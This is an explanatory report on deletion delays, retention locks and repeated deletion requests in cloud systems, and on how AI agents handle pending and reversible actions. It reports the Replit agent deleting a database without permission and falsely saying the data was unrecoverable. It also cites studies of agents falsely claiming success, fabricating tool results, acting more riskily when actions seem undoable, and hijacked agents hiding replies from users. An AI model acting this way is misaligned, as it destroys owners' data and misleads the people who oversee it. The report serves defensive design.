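Some of these loops come from programs that restore a declared state, such as a list of the resources that should exist, or retry any unfinished task. These programs treat a cancelled deletion as one more difference to correct. Others come from an attacker who repeats a request on purpose, hoping that reviewers will tire of refusing it. Reviewers may not know which they are dealing with, because both look like the same request arriving repeatedly.

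### Programs that undo each other's work

Kubernetes, a widely used system for running applications across many servers, relies on controllers, which are programs that compare the live system with a desired state and correct any differences. *When Kubernetes controllers fight over replicas* (2026) describes two controllers that removed and recreated a production service every six minutes. KEDA shut the service down whenever it was idle, to save money. ArgoCD then restarted it because its configuration file specified one running copy.

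The logs showed the service starting repeatedly, which looked like a crash, but Kubernetes' restart counter stayed at zero because each cycle created a new copy instead of restarting the old one. The team's configuration files already contained a rule telling ArgoCD to leave the number of copies to KEDA. The rule had never reached the live system because someone had installed that part of ArgoCD by hand and nothing updated it afterwards. The team applied the rule and automated later updates.

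The copies were replaceable, so the loop destroyed no data. Red Hat's *OpenShift GitOps creating a large amount of "OperationCompleted" events in RHOCP 4* describes a similar loop, in which a deployment tool and outside automation kept overwriting each other's changes. In an example from *Kivi* (2023), three controllers looped endlessly as one evicted running copies, another replaced them, and a third assigned the replacements to servers.

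Software can detect fast loops. According to Google Cloud's *Controller fights*, the Config Sync tool reports an error when something updates one of its managed objects more than five times a minute. The loop between KEDA and ArgoCD made two changes every six minutes, far below that threshold. A deletion loop would probably be even slower, because each cycle has to wait for a person to cancel the deletion.

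Slow loops can last for years, as Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2017) found in *Even good bots fight*, a study of bots that edited 13 language editions of Wikipedia between 2001 and 2010. Bots on the English edition undid other bots' edits 105 times each on average, and the typical gap between one reversal and the next was about a month. Most of the disagreements concerned links between language editions. Tsvetkova and colleagues believe these disagreements stopped after 2013, when many editions began to take those links from one shared database.

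AWS's published pattern for monitoring encryption keys has an optional setting that automatically cancels scheduled deletions. AWS's compliance check *kms-cmk-not-scheduled-for-deletion* flags every key that is pending deletion unless the owner limits the check to certain keys. Neither distinguishes a mistaken deletion from a planned one. The automatic cancellation could therefore end up in a loop with an agent that keeps scheduling a key's deletion. The data would survive for as long as the automation works, but applications that need the key may fail.

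### What cancelling does to the clock and the resource

The harm from a loop of cancelling and rescheduling depends partly on whether each new request gets a full window. AWS KMS restarts the waiting period with every successful request. If a system instead counted from the first request, rescheduling a deletion on the sixth day of a 7-day window would leave reviewers one day.

KMS also rejects a deletion request for a key that is already pending deletion, so repeating the request can't bring the date forward. But after a cancellation the requester chooses the wait again, so a key that had 30 days the first time may have only 7 the next, unless the owner's policy prevents it. Google Cloud avoids this by fixing the wait when someone creates the key, normally between 24 hours and 120 days, according to Google Cloud's *Key version states*.

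Cancelling the deletion of a KMS key leaves it disabled, and anyone with permission can immediately schedule its deletion again. If a program cancels each deletion but nobody enables the key, it alternates between pending deletion and disabled, and applications can't use it in either state. A single deletion request is therefore enough to cause an outage that lasts until someone enables the key, even if the key is never deleted.

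Thalassa Cloud's *KMS key lifecycle* describes a different rule, under which cancelling a key's deletion returns the key to active status. This ends the outage sooner, but it would be wrong for a key that staff had disabled on purpose, perhaps because they suspected a thief had a copy. The safest rule is to return the resource to its state before the deletion request.

Suppose each cycle puts a resource out of service for *d* hours, and it then works for *g* hours until the next request. The share of time it is unavailable is

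*d*/(*d* + *g*).

If an agent schedules a key's deletion at 9 every morning, and staff cancel the deletion and re-enable the key at 3 in the afternoon, the key is unavailable for a quarter of the time. Responding within an hour would cut this to about 4%. But if the agent schedules the deletion again an hour after the key is re-enabled, even a one-hour response leaves the key unavailable half the time.

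If the owner has copied a KMS key to several regions, KMS can't delete the primary key until the last copy is gone. A primary scheduled for deletion is unusable while it waits, possibly indefinitely. If a reviewer saves the copies but forgets the primary, the primary stays unusable with no deletion date, so the reviewer has to cancel its deletion as well.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose reviewers catch each attempt with probability *p*, and the result of one attempt doesn't affect the next. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

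1 − *p*^*k*.

If reviewers catch each attempt with probability *p* = 0.95, they have a 5% chance of missing a single attempt and a 64% chance of missing at least one in 20. Even reviewers who catch 99% of attempts have an 18% chance of missing at least one in 20. To keep that chance at 5%, they would have to catch about 99.7% of attempts.

Cancelling quickly gives the requester time for more attempts. If an agent schedules a deletion again as soon as someone cancels it, a team that takes a day to cancel faces 20 attempts in 20 days, while a team that takes a week faces them over 20 weeks. Quick cancellation is still better because it shortens outages and leaves time to correct an error, but the team also needs a way to stop the repeated attempts.

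The assumption that attempts are independent is probably wrong. Reviewers may get bored with a request they have refused many times, or they may recognise it and become more careful. The table compares three invented cases, each with a 95% chance of catching the first attempt.

| Attempts | Reviewers always catch 95% | Catch rate falls by 2 percentage points each time | Miss rate halves each time |
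|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 38% | 9% |
| 10 | 40% | 78% | 10% |
| 20 | 64% | Over 99% | 10% |

*Chance that at least one attempt succeeds*

If reviewers' miss rate halves with each attempt, the total risk stays below 10% however many times the requester tries. Repeated attempts are therefore dangerous mainly when reviewers don't learn from earlier ones.

### Do repeated warnings make people less careful?

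Research on false alarms gives some reason to expect that people will pay less attention to a deletion warning when an earlier one was cancelled. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* cites studies in which frequent false alarms lowered operators' trust, and operators then responded more slowly and less often. *Exploring False Warnings and Modalities for Emergency Vehicle Alerts* describes the same risk for drivers.

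Other results are less clear. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that participants in one experiment ignored warnings regardless of how reliable the system was. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one study false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a hazard.

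Each notice in a deletion loop concerns a deletion that somebody needs to cancel, so it isn't a false alarm in the usual sense. It may still arrive among many notices that need no action. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites measurements from one large security centre, where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks.

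People may also silence a repeated alert instead of ignoring it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exclusions added to suppress false alarms build up in sets of detection rules and stay there. If someone mutes notices about a database because an agent keeps scheduling it for deletion, the next request may go through unnoticed.

Login prompts are a closer comparison, because an attacker can repeat them. Many services send a prompt to the user's phone and require approval before the login proceeds. In a lab study, Jubur, Shrestha and colleagues (2021, *Bypassing Push-based Second Factor and Passwordless Authentication with Human-Indistinguishable Notifications*) found that participants accepted 83% of prompts that came from someone else's login attempt, and 68% when the prompt contained no faked information. From the 68% figure, they calculate success rates of about 90% for two attempts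 and 97% for three. The calculation assumes that every attempt is equally likely to succeed, so it doesn't show whether people become more or less careful as the prompts repeat.

At least one person stayed careful for much longer. Parth Patel, an entrepreneur, told KrebsOnSecurity that he had to decline more than 100 prompts to reset an account password. If he had had a 68% chance of accepting each one independently, he would almost certainly have accepted at least one. Someone who has recognised an attack can evidently keep refusing, though one case doesn't show how many people would.

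Unnecessary notices also annoy people who want to be notified. In *Understanding Users' Interaction with Login Notifications* (2022), more than 95% of participants expected services to send login notifications, but over 90% didn't want one for every login. About 15% explicitly expressed fatigue.

Deletions that complete by default are riskier than logins in one respect, because they go through if the reviewer doesn't respond. A login fails if nobody answers the prompt, so an attacker needs the user to approve it by mistake.

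### Compound's three votes

In 2024 an investor known as Humpy made three similar requests for money from Compound, a cryptocurrency lending service run by a DAO. Opponents defeated the first two, and the third passed.

On 6 May 2024, Humpy asked the DAO to invest 92,000 of its COMP tokens in a product run by Humpy's group, the Golden Boys (*Treasury to Invest 5% of COMP holdings into goldCOMP Vault*). Haig reports in *Compound Community Accuses Notorious Whale Of Engineering Governance Attack* that 88% of nearly 807,000 votes went against the proposal, and Humpy withdrew it.

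The group tried again on 15 July with added controls on how it could use the money. The vote count in Tally's *Trust Setup for DAO investment into GoldCOMP* (2024) shows that this proposal also failed. The day after voting ended, the group submitted a third proposal under the same title, this time asking for 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million. The description still gave the purpose as earning interest on 5% of the treasury's idle tokens.

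| | Proposal 247 (May) | Proposal 279 (mid-July) | Proposal 289 (late July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMP requested | 92,000 | 92,000 | 499,000 |
| Votes for | About 97,000 | 118,530 | 682,191 |
| Votes against | About 710,000 | 578,660 | 633,636 |
| Share against | 88% | 83% | 48% |

Voting on Proposal 289 ran from a Thursday night to Sunday 28 July. Michael Lewellen, a security adviser to Compound, had warned that the timing seemed intended to catch members when they were less active. In *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*, Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) calculate that about 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Until then the proposal had about 118,600 votes, almost exactly as many as Proposal 279 had received when it lost, so opponents watching the count had little reason to expect a different result.

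Pahari and colleagues suggest that voters had become complacent, writing that fewer votes were cast against each successive proposal. The counts only partly support this. Opposition fell between May and mid-July, but then rose by about 55,000 votes for Proposal 289, according to the totals in The Block's *$24 million Compound Finance proposal passed by whale over DAO objections* (2024). The biggest change was in support, which rose nearly sixfold. The group had gathered more than 680,000 tokens, some borrowed from Compound itself, while forum members suspected it held about 325,000. Complacency may still have decided the outcome, because the roughly 710,000 votes against the May proposal would have defeated Proposal 289.

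The repeated attempts may also have given the group useful information. *Anatomy and antidote for Compound War* interprets Proposal 279 as a test of how many votes opponents could gather. Humpy denied trying to steal anything and said the added controls prevented the group from diverting the money.

The money didn't move immediately, because Compound holds approved proposals for two days. Members used the time to prepare Proposal 290. CoinDesk's *COMP Down 6.7% after Supposed 'Governance Attack' on Compound DAO* (2024) describes it as an attempt to limit what the group could do. On 29 July Bryan Colligan, Compound's head of business development, offered a settlement. Under the terms given in Haig's *Compound Agrees To Distribute 30% Of Reserves To COMP Stakers*, Compound would introduce a product that paid 30% of its current and future reserves to people who deposited COMP, and Humpy would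 cancel Proposal 289. If Humpy refused by the end of the day, Compound would go ahead with Proposal 290 and remove the group's voting power. Humpy then cancelled Proposal 289.

The delay saved the 499,000 COMP, but Compound had to bargain for it because nobody had the power to cancel the proposal outright. Compound later created a role with that power.

Much of this story concerns voting and doesn't apply to deletions. The outcome depended on who had more votes, as at Build Finance, whereas one authorised person can cancel a deletion. Deletions also have no direct equivalent of last-minute votes, so the usual remedy for those doesn't apply either. That remedy is an option from the software company OpenZeppelin that keeps voting open for a minimum time after enough people have voted.

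A requester can still learn from each refusal, choose a weekend for the next attempt, and ask to delete much more under a familiar title. A reviewer who has already cancelled "remove old test volumes" four times may not notice that the fifth request includes a production database.

### Stopping the loop

When a program restores a declared state, someone has to correct that state. For example, if a configuration file omits a database the company wants to keep, the program will keep trying to remove it until someone adds it to the file. Google Cloud also suggests leaving the disputed setting to one controller or switching the other off. A deletion notice should therefore name the rule or task behind the request, so that the person who cancels the deletion knows what to fix.

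Correcting the cause can take days, so the cancellation should create a hold. Further requests to delete the resource then fail until an authorised person lifts the hold. In the earlier example, the hold reduces the number of chances for a loss from 20 to one, and the risk from 64% to 5%. The error message should give the reason for the hold and tell programs not to retry.

KMS doesn't prevent a key from being scheduled for deletion again after a cancellation, but its owner can. AWS allows changes to a key's policy while the key is pending deletion, so a reviewer can block further deletion requests before cancelling the current one. This works only if the agent doesn't have permission to change the policy back. If the block depended on tagging the key, the agent could schedule deletion again before the tag was added, because KMS doesn't accept new tags until someone has cancelled the deletion.

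A hold shouldn't expire by itself. Compound's new power to cancel proposals expired on its set date, 17 February 2025. The proposal to restore it, Tally's *Renew Proposal Guardian Role for the Community Multisig* (2025), came more than five weeks later. The power lapsed again that September. Regularly reminding the owner about a forgotten hold is safer than giving the hold an end date, and keeping the data longer usually takes only some extra storage.

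Lifting the hold should require approval from a second person, who should first ask the person who cancelled the deletion why they did so. If nobody answers, the data now stays instead of being deleted. An approved deletion should still wait out its full delay.

Requiring a second person's approval doesn't make unlimited attempts safe. Suppose the second person wrongly approves 35% of requests, and reviewers then miss 5% of the approved deletions. If all these mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one deletion goes through in 20 attempts is about 30%. The second person may also get tired of refusing, so the system should limit how often anyone can ask.

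One way to limit repeated deletion requests is to lengthen the wait after each cancellation. The system could refuse new requests for one day after the first cancellation, two days after the second, then four, and so on. A requester would get at most nine attempts in a year instead of 365. If each attempt has a 95% chance of being caught, the chance of a loss over the year would fall from near certainty to 37%. That is still too high for important data, so growing intervals should supplement a hold rather than replace it. They suit low-value resources, where asking a second person each time would cost more than the data is worth.

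The system should keep its cancellation history by resource, not by requester. An agent may use a new session or credential on every attempt, and two agents may take turns without knowing about each other. Humpy's group used 29 blockchain addresses, according to Pahari and colleagues. A count for the resource would keep rising even if the count for each requester started again at one every time. The history should cover the resource's whole life, because a limit measured in minutes would miss a loop that repeats once a month.

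If programs delete and recreate a resource, the replacement needs to keep the history of earlier copies. Kubernetes' restart counter stayed at zero throughout the delete-and-recreate loop between KEDA and ArgoCD because every copy was new.

The notice to reviewers should state how many times people have cancelled the deletion, who cancelled it last and why, and what has changed since then. For Compound's third proposal, such a notice would have shown at the top that the amount had increased from 92,000 tokens in the second proposal to 499,000.

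## How do AI agents handle delayed and reversible actions?

How much protection a deletion delay gives depends partly on whether the agent knows the deletion is still pending, keeps track of the time left and tells its user that someone can still cancel it. The evidence on this consists of one well-known accident, several experiments on related skills and a few proposed designs. No published experiment appears to have tested AI agents with a real deletion window and measured what they did during it.

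### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Replit sells a coding agent that builds software from plain-language instructions. In July 2025, the agent deleted a database without permission while working for Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for entrepreneurs. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* reports that the agent admitted a "catastrophic error in judgment" and told Lemkin that the data could not be restored.

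The second statement was false. Replit's checkpoints, which are saved earlier states of a project, reversed the deletion. Replit's spokesperson, Patrick Purvis, said the agent had hallucinated, which means it had presented something untrue as fact.

The same false statement could also defeat a deletion delay, although checkpoints are a different safeguard. The chance of cancellation cannot exceed *q*, the probability that a notice reaches someone able to cancel. If a share *b* of owners believe the agent and stop looking for a way to recover the data, that limit falls to *q*(1 − *b*). With *q* = 0.9 and a third of owners misled, the limit is 60%, however long the window is.

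Replit changed its agent to search Replit's documentation so that it can give users more accurate information. The agent in the PocketOS case had not read its provider's documentation either, so this is a sensible fix, but it works only if the documentation describes recovery. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agent systems. Monitoring records were clearly visible in 37 of them, and recovery in only two. The sample was not random, and some of the systems may have recovery features that their documents leave out, but an agent that relies on those documents would not find them.

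### Do agents keep track of time?

A language model has no internal clock, so it can infer the time only from its input, such as timestamps in a log or the output of a clock tool.

Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, tested whether 18 models could detect when their information was out of date. In each test conversation, the model had already looked something up or carried out an action. After a gap, the user asked a follow-up question, such as whether an earlier booking still held. The scores measured agreement with people's judgments of whether the model should check again or answer from what it already had. Guessing would score 50%, while the best model scored just above 55% without timestamps and none scored above 65% with them.

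Adding timestamps made most models check more often, even when nothing was likely to have changed. Models also checked more as conversations got longer, which suggests they partly judged elapsed time by the number of messages. A general reminder to be aware of elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped a few reasoning models, and extra training on such cases helped a lot. The models were from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

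*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested three recent agents on 222 tasks. In one experiment, each agent estimated how long it had taken to finish a task. The estimates were almost exact when the agent had a tool that gave the elapsed time, and about as accurate when it had only the ordinary record of its session. When the researchers removed timestamps and other clues, GPT-5.6 Sol's estimates were typically wrong by a factor of 5.4, and those of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 by a factor of about 2.6. The largest errors came mostly from short questions.

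This matters for deletions because a window usually outlasts the session in which the agent made the request. A later session may start from a short summary with no date, such as "deleted the old database". An agent that underestimated the elapsed time by a factor of 2.6 would think less than three days had passed when a 7-day window was about to close. This is only an illustration, since the experiment didn't cover such long periods. Writing the purge date into the agent's notes avoids the problem.

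Owners also shouldn't rely on an agent to come back and check a deletion before the purge. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents to work for a set time, GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of that time in 63% of runs, but Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. On the longest request for each task, Fable stopped early in 89% of runs, typically after less than a third of the requested time. No request was longer than 60 hours, which is well short of a 7-day window. An ordinary scheduled job is a safer way to send a reminder.

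Agents also have trouble with actions they schedule for later. In tests in a simulated home, *Words to World* (2026) found that the best agent met every timing requirement on 10 of 15 tasks. The difficulties included managing pending work and checking that an action achieved its intended effect in time.

### Do agents treat pending work as finished?

Agents often report success when they have failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared the agent's closing message with the state of the database in 9,876 recorded customer-service conversations. When agents failed, they still claimed success in 45% of airline conversations and 47% of retail conversations.

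The figure for telecom support was only 3%. In those tasks a simulated customer could check the result independently, which may have discouraged false claims, though the tasks also differed in other ways. If independent checking explains the low figure, that is a reason to send a deletion's status directly to the resource's owner instead of relying on the agent's summary.

A pending deletion is harder to report correctly than the failures in these tests. "I have deleted the database" is true only in the sense that the provider accepted the request. The data still exists, so the statement misleads both someone who wants it back and someone who needs it erased by a legal deadline.

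A reply of "success" does little to correct the agent. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) describes 1,920 trials in which researchers introduced faults into agents' tools. Agents treated the failure as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a wrong value in the expected format. Some of that 58.8% was probably luck, because agents also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault. Telling agents to check after each call did not eliminate the difference between the two kinds of failure.

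Agents also tend to go wrong as soon as they read a misleading reply. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), agents confidently presented a made-up result in between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool. This happened when they accepted the bad data on first reading it, before retrying anything. A second model that checked the tools' outputs reduced the problem. This is a reason to include a deletion's pending status in the first reply, and not only on a status page that the agent might never open.

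An agent can also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a deletion has failed because the resource is still there. Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, distinguish between a tool's reply and its actual effect, which may appear late, only in part or without any reply. They built a wrapper that checks the system's state before retrying a call whose outcome is unclear. It also gives each request an identifier so that the server can ignore duplicates. In 300 simulated runs with one small model, the wrapper greatly reduced duplicate actions with little loss in task success.

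The wrapper's check can return three results: the effect has happened, it hasn't, or the state is unclear. A pending deletion needs a fourth result for when the provider has accepted the request and will carry it out later. Without it, a wrapper that checks only whether the resource still exists would send the request again. The Railway customer who tried to delete one volume in several different ways had a similar problem.

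Agents also struggle when results arrive while they are working on something else. In *Async-RBench*, Zeng, Ou and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents 200 tasks in which a main agent delegated work to others. The agents completed 29.7% of tasks on average when all the results arrived together, and 26.0% when the results arrived one at a time during the work. All nine did worse in the second case. In some runs the main agent finished before using a result it needed, or acted on an assumption before looking at the evidence.

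The agents handled duplicate messages worst. The correct response was usually to leave finished work alone, and repeating it could cause harm. A reminder about a pending deletion is also a repeated message, so an agent that receives one might schedule the deletion again or redo a related step. Sending reminders only to people avoids this.

These experiments cover messages and results that arrive within a single task, not a purge two weeks later. They give good reason to expect agents to make mistakes with deletion windows, but they don't show how often.

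### Do agents take more risks when they can undo an action?

People may reasonably be less careful with an action they can reverse, and some agents appear to behave the same way. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested how agents act on incomplete information from a tool, and repeated some of the tests with a reversible action. When the action was reversible, four of the 13 agents went ahead more often in one condition, by 21 to 44 percentage points, and three did so in another, by 29 to 38 points. In a third condition, 11 of the 12 agents that acted told the user about it in at most half of those runs.

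A deletion delay could therefore increase the number of wrong deletions. Suppose an agent requests a wrong deletion in a share *r*₀ of doubtful cases when deletion is permanent, and in a larger share *r*₁ when it is recoverable. If people cancel a wrong deletion with probability *P*, the delay reduces losses only if

*r*₁(1 − *P*) < *r*₀.

With *r*₀ = 20% and *r*₁ = 50%, the delay reduces losses only if people cancel more than 60% of wrong deletions. In the earlier example with reliable notices, a 2-day window gave a 57% chance of cancellation, so losses would be 21.5%, slightly more than the 20% with no delay. A 7-day window gave an 87% chance, which would reduce losses to 6.5%. The two rates are invented, and most of the agents did not show such large increases, but designers should measure the increase before they tell an agent that its deletions are recoverable.

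In the same experiments, telling an agent how many other records depended on the one it was about to change stopped it about as often as listing all of those records. A deletion tool might make agents more careful by showing this count before it accepts a request.

### Labelling tools by whether anyone can undo them

Several proposals would have software consider recovery before an agent acts. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, propose five "Reversibility Classes" for the tools that agents use:

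| Class | Meaning | Example for deletions |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Listing the files in a folder |
| R1 | Restorable | Deleting a private file after saving a copy that the agent can put back |
| R2 | Compensable at a limited, known cost | Deleting a test server that the agent can rebuild for a small fee |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Deleting a production database that only an administrator can restore |
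| R4 | Irreversible | Purging the only copy |

By default, their software asks a person to approve anything in R2 to R4 and leaves R0 and R1 to existing rules.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for connecting the two. MCP has optional labels for marking a tool as read-only or destructive, for example, but none for how to undo an action, who can undo it or how long they have. Waghmare and Sufi's registry classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers and has an optional field for the undo window. Its classes disagreed with the MCP labels on 118 of the 481 tools for which the two could be compared. For 20 tools, relying on the MCP labels would have skipped an approval that the registry required, and for 41 it would have added one that the registry didn't require.

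The registry is a draft, and its labels are uncertain. Sufi, one of its two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools with help from an AI system and classified 148 of them. Only 75 of those ratings matched the registry, and 67 were higher than the registry's. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who could carry out a recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the change.

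Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded agent runs to see where their software would have asked for approval. Attackers had achieved their goal in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the attack's success to a particular action. The software would have paused all 29 actions for approval, whereas a simpler rule based on whether a tool reads or writes would have paused 18.

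That result provides almost no evidence about deletion, because all 11 additional cases depended on a rule that treats reading a web page as a possible way to leak data. When the researchers treated reading a web page as an ordinary read, the software stopped 18 actions, the same number as the simpler rule. The recordings also came from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody observed how an agent or a person would have reacted to the approval requests.

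In 1,209 harmless runs, the software would have made 1,904 requests, or about 1.6 per run, compared with 1,895 under the simpler rule. People already approve many permission requests without reading them properly, so a deletion notice would have to compete with the others for their attention.

Waghmare and Sufi's recovery tests are more useful for deletions because they show that an undo command may restore less than people expect. In one test, a colleague edited a file after the agent had changed it, and restoring the saved copy erased the colleague's work every time. When the two edits were in different paragraphs, merging the versions removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's. If someone has started using a replacement for a deleted database, staff should restore the original as a separate copy rather than overwrite the replacement.

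None of the tests covered an undo period that runs out, although this is the main feature of a deletion delay. A deletion with a 7-day window may be recoverable on day 6 and irreversible on day 8. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) uses a similar set of four classes, also without a time limit. It argues that once an agent has taken an irreversible action, a better planner can't reduce the resulting loss, and only different tools can. This follows almost directly from the paper's definitions, but it is a good reason to build the delay into the deletion service rather than the agent's instructions.

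### Two ways to provide an undo step

A tool can prepare to undo an action before taking it. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for agents that work on the same resources at the same time. Each tool has one part that saves whatever the undo will need, another that carries out the action, and a third that can reverse it. Before a tool deletes a database, for example, it saves the structure and all the rows. If an action can't be undone, such as sending an email to an outsider, the system holds it until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished.

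Lyu and colleagues tested CoAgent on ten sets of tasks in which agents interfered with each other. CoAgent's results were within 5% of those from running the agents one at a time, and it was 1.4 times as fast. Agents with no coordination succeeded in 13% of trials.

CoAgent's undo is for conflicts between agents, not for mistakes people discover later. It deletes the saved data when the agent's session commits its work, so nobody can use it to recover a database they miss the following week. To turn this into a deletion delay, the owner would have to keep the saved data for a fixed time after the session, somewhere the agent can't change it. For a large database, that could be slow and expensive.

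Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, take a different approach. Their software saves nothing. Before each action, it searches a hand-written set of rules for steps that would reverse it, and gives each step a score from 0 to 1. An exact reversal gets the full weight that the rules' author assigned, a partial one loses a fraction for fees or other losses, and an irreversible action scores 0. The score for the whole sequence is that of its weakest step:

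*φ* = min(*φ*₁, *φ*₂, …, *φ*ₙ).

POLAR blocks any action that scores below 0.80. For instance, if cancelling a booking recovers only three quarters of its value, the score is at most 0.75, so the agent can't make the booking.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on three kinds of customer-service task. It raised the average score in only eight of the 18 combinations. Four of the six models did better on airline tasks, but five did worse on retail tasks, where one model's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213. The scores measure task completion, not how much harm POLAR prevented, but they show that blocking every action without a good undo can make an agent much less useful.

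POLAR's rules can include a reversal that works only under a certain condition, which could be "before the purge date". But POLAR checks the condition when the agent asks to act, and the window for undoing a deletion is always open at that moment. Unless the rules give short windows a lower weight, a deletion with a 10-minute window would score the same as one with a 30-day window.

CoAgent's method is therefore better suited to important data, because it creates a restorable copy. POLAR's method uses fewer resources and can stop an irreversible action, but the reversal it finds may not work. Neither method notifies the owner of a pending deletion, so both still need the notices described earlier.

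### What a deletion tool should reply

The simplest improvement is to change the tool's reply. Suppose an agent must replace a database called "orders" with a new one of the same name. It requests deletion of the old database on 7 December 2026, and the provider has a 14-day deletion window. The tool replies "success".

The agent could easily conclude that the database is gone. It might tell its user that the data is permanently deleted, and then delete the backups because they no longer seem to belong to anything. Its request to create the new database fails because the old one still has the name. The agent may then send the deletion request again or look for a way to purge the database.

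A better reply would contain the following:

| Information | Reply |
|---|---|
| State | Pending deletion. The provider has accepted the request, and the data is still recoverable. |
| Completion time | The purge is due on 21 December 2026 at 09:00 UTC unless someone cancels it. It is now 7 December 2026, 09:00 UTC. |
| How to cancel | Use the "restore database" tool, or ask an administrator to restore it from the database's page. |
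| Who was notified | The database's owner and the on-call team. |
| What not to assume yet | The data is not erased, the name "orders" is not free, and the backups may still be needed. |
| What to do next | Nothing. Do not send the request again. Tell the user that the deletion is scheduled and give the purge date. |

The A2A protocol, which agents use to give each other tasks, lets them tell an accepted request from a finished one, as AWS's reply for encryption keys does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists "submitted", "working", "completed", "failed" and "canceled" among the states a task can have.

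The instruction for cancelling may be the most valuable part of the reply to a delayed deletion. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) tested software that adds a warning when a tool's result looks wrong and lists other tools the agent could use to recover. Across four models, this raised the share of completed tasks from 10.9% to 28.1%. Without the list of tools, the warning alone produced no improvement, and adding more detail about the fault made no measurable difference. Those agents were dealing with bad data rather than deletions, but the result suggests that a reply saying only "this deletion is recoverable" will help less than one that also names the recovery tool.

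The full reply should prevent several of the mistakes described above. An agent that has just read how to restore a database is less likely to tell its user that recovery is impossible, as Replit's agent did. It also has less reason to repeat the request, remove the backups or build on a name that isn't free. The reply does little to help an agent that has chosen the wrong database, because everything in it will be correct. The tool should therefore show the database's size, last use and number of dependent services before it accepts the request, so that the agent has a chance to notice the mistake.

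Nobody appears to have tested such a reply. Researchers could use a simulated cloud to give one group of agents the short version and another the full version, then move the clock forward. They could count each group's false reports, repeated requests and deleted backups. On the tenth day, a simulated user could ask a new session whether the data is still recoverable.

The provider's reply only gives information, so it doesn't restrain a hostile requester. An attacker's script can ignore the advice, and a hijacked agent can hide the reply from its user. The provider therefore has to notify the owner directly. The reply shouldn't reveal whether anyone has read that notice, because an attacker could then learn whether anyone is watching.

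The reply may not restrain an agent that treats the delay as an obstacle either, because the reply confirms that the data still exists. Whoever writes the agent's instructions can avoid this by asking it to schedule the deletion, so that the task is complete once the provider accepts the request. The agent then doesn't need permission to purge anything.

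## Who should control a pending deletion?

An agent that can't purge data can still cause data loss if it can shorten the deletion delay, remove the people who would cancel the deletion, or confirm its own request. Designers have to decide who holds each of these powers.

### Limiting the window in AWS KMS

Requesters can choose a waiting period of 7 to 30 days before a KMS key is deleted, but the key's owner can narrow that range by adding a condition to the key's policy or to the policies attached to users. In an example from AWS, KMS rejects any deletion request with a wait shorter than 22 days. A request that doesn't specify a wait still works, because it gets the default of 30 days.

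The condition doesn't restrain anyone who can edit the policy, because a policy change has no waiting period. Only AWS's seven-day minimum still applies to them. An agent that manages keys therefore shouldn't have permission to change key policies.

When a key has copies in several regions, the requester doesn't control when the countdown starts. AWS says that the wait for the primary key begins only after KMS has deleted the last copy, and that the reply to the request gives no deletion date. A notice sent on the day of the request can't include the date, so reviewers need another notice when the countdown begins.

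### Retention locks in Azure and AWS

A retention lock takes the decision away from the requester. Azure and AWS offer several, and they differ mainly in who can still remove them:

| Lock | What it prevents | Who can still change it | When it becomes permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azure Key Vault purge protection | Purging a deleted vault, key or secret before its recovery period ends | Nobody, including Microsoft | When the owner turns it on |
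| S3 Object Lock, governance mode | Permanently deleting a version of an object before a set date | Users with a special bypass permission | Never |
| S3 Object Lock, compliance mode | Permanently deleting a version of an object before a set date | Nobody can shorten it, but users with permission can extend it | As soon as it applies to the version |
| AWS Backup Vault Lock, governance mode | Deleting backups early or changing how long the vault keeps them | Users with sufficient permissions | Never |
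| AWS Backup Vault Lock, compliance mode | Deleting backups early or changing how long the vault keeps them | Users with permission during a grace period, then nobody, including AWS | When the grace period ends, at least three days after someone creates the lock |

Purge protection guarantees the length of the wait but doesn't stop the deletion. A deleted key becomes unavailable immediately, and Azure purges it at the end of the recovery period unless someone recovers it. Even recovering a whole vault in time may not restore the service. According to Microsoft, Azure removes the vault's role assignments, which determine who can use it, and staff have to recreate them.

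In S3's governance mode, the bypass permission is easy to use by accident. AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock* explains that the web console requests the override automatically, so someone with the permission could delete a locked object there without noticing the lock. Administrators and agents that operate a browser should do their ordinary work from accounts without this permission.

An ordinary delete request for a locked S3 object appears to succeed, but S3 only adds a delete marker, so an agent could easily report that the data is gone.

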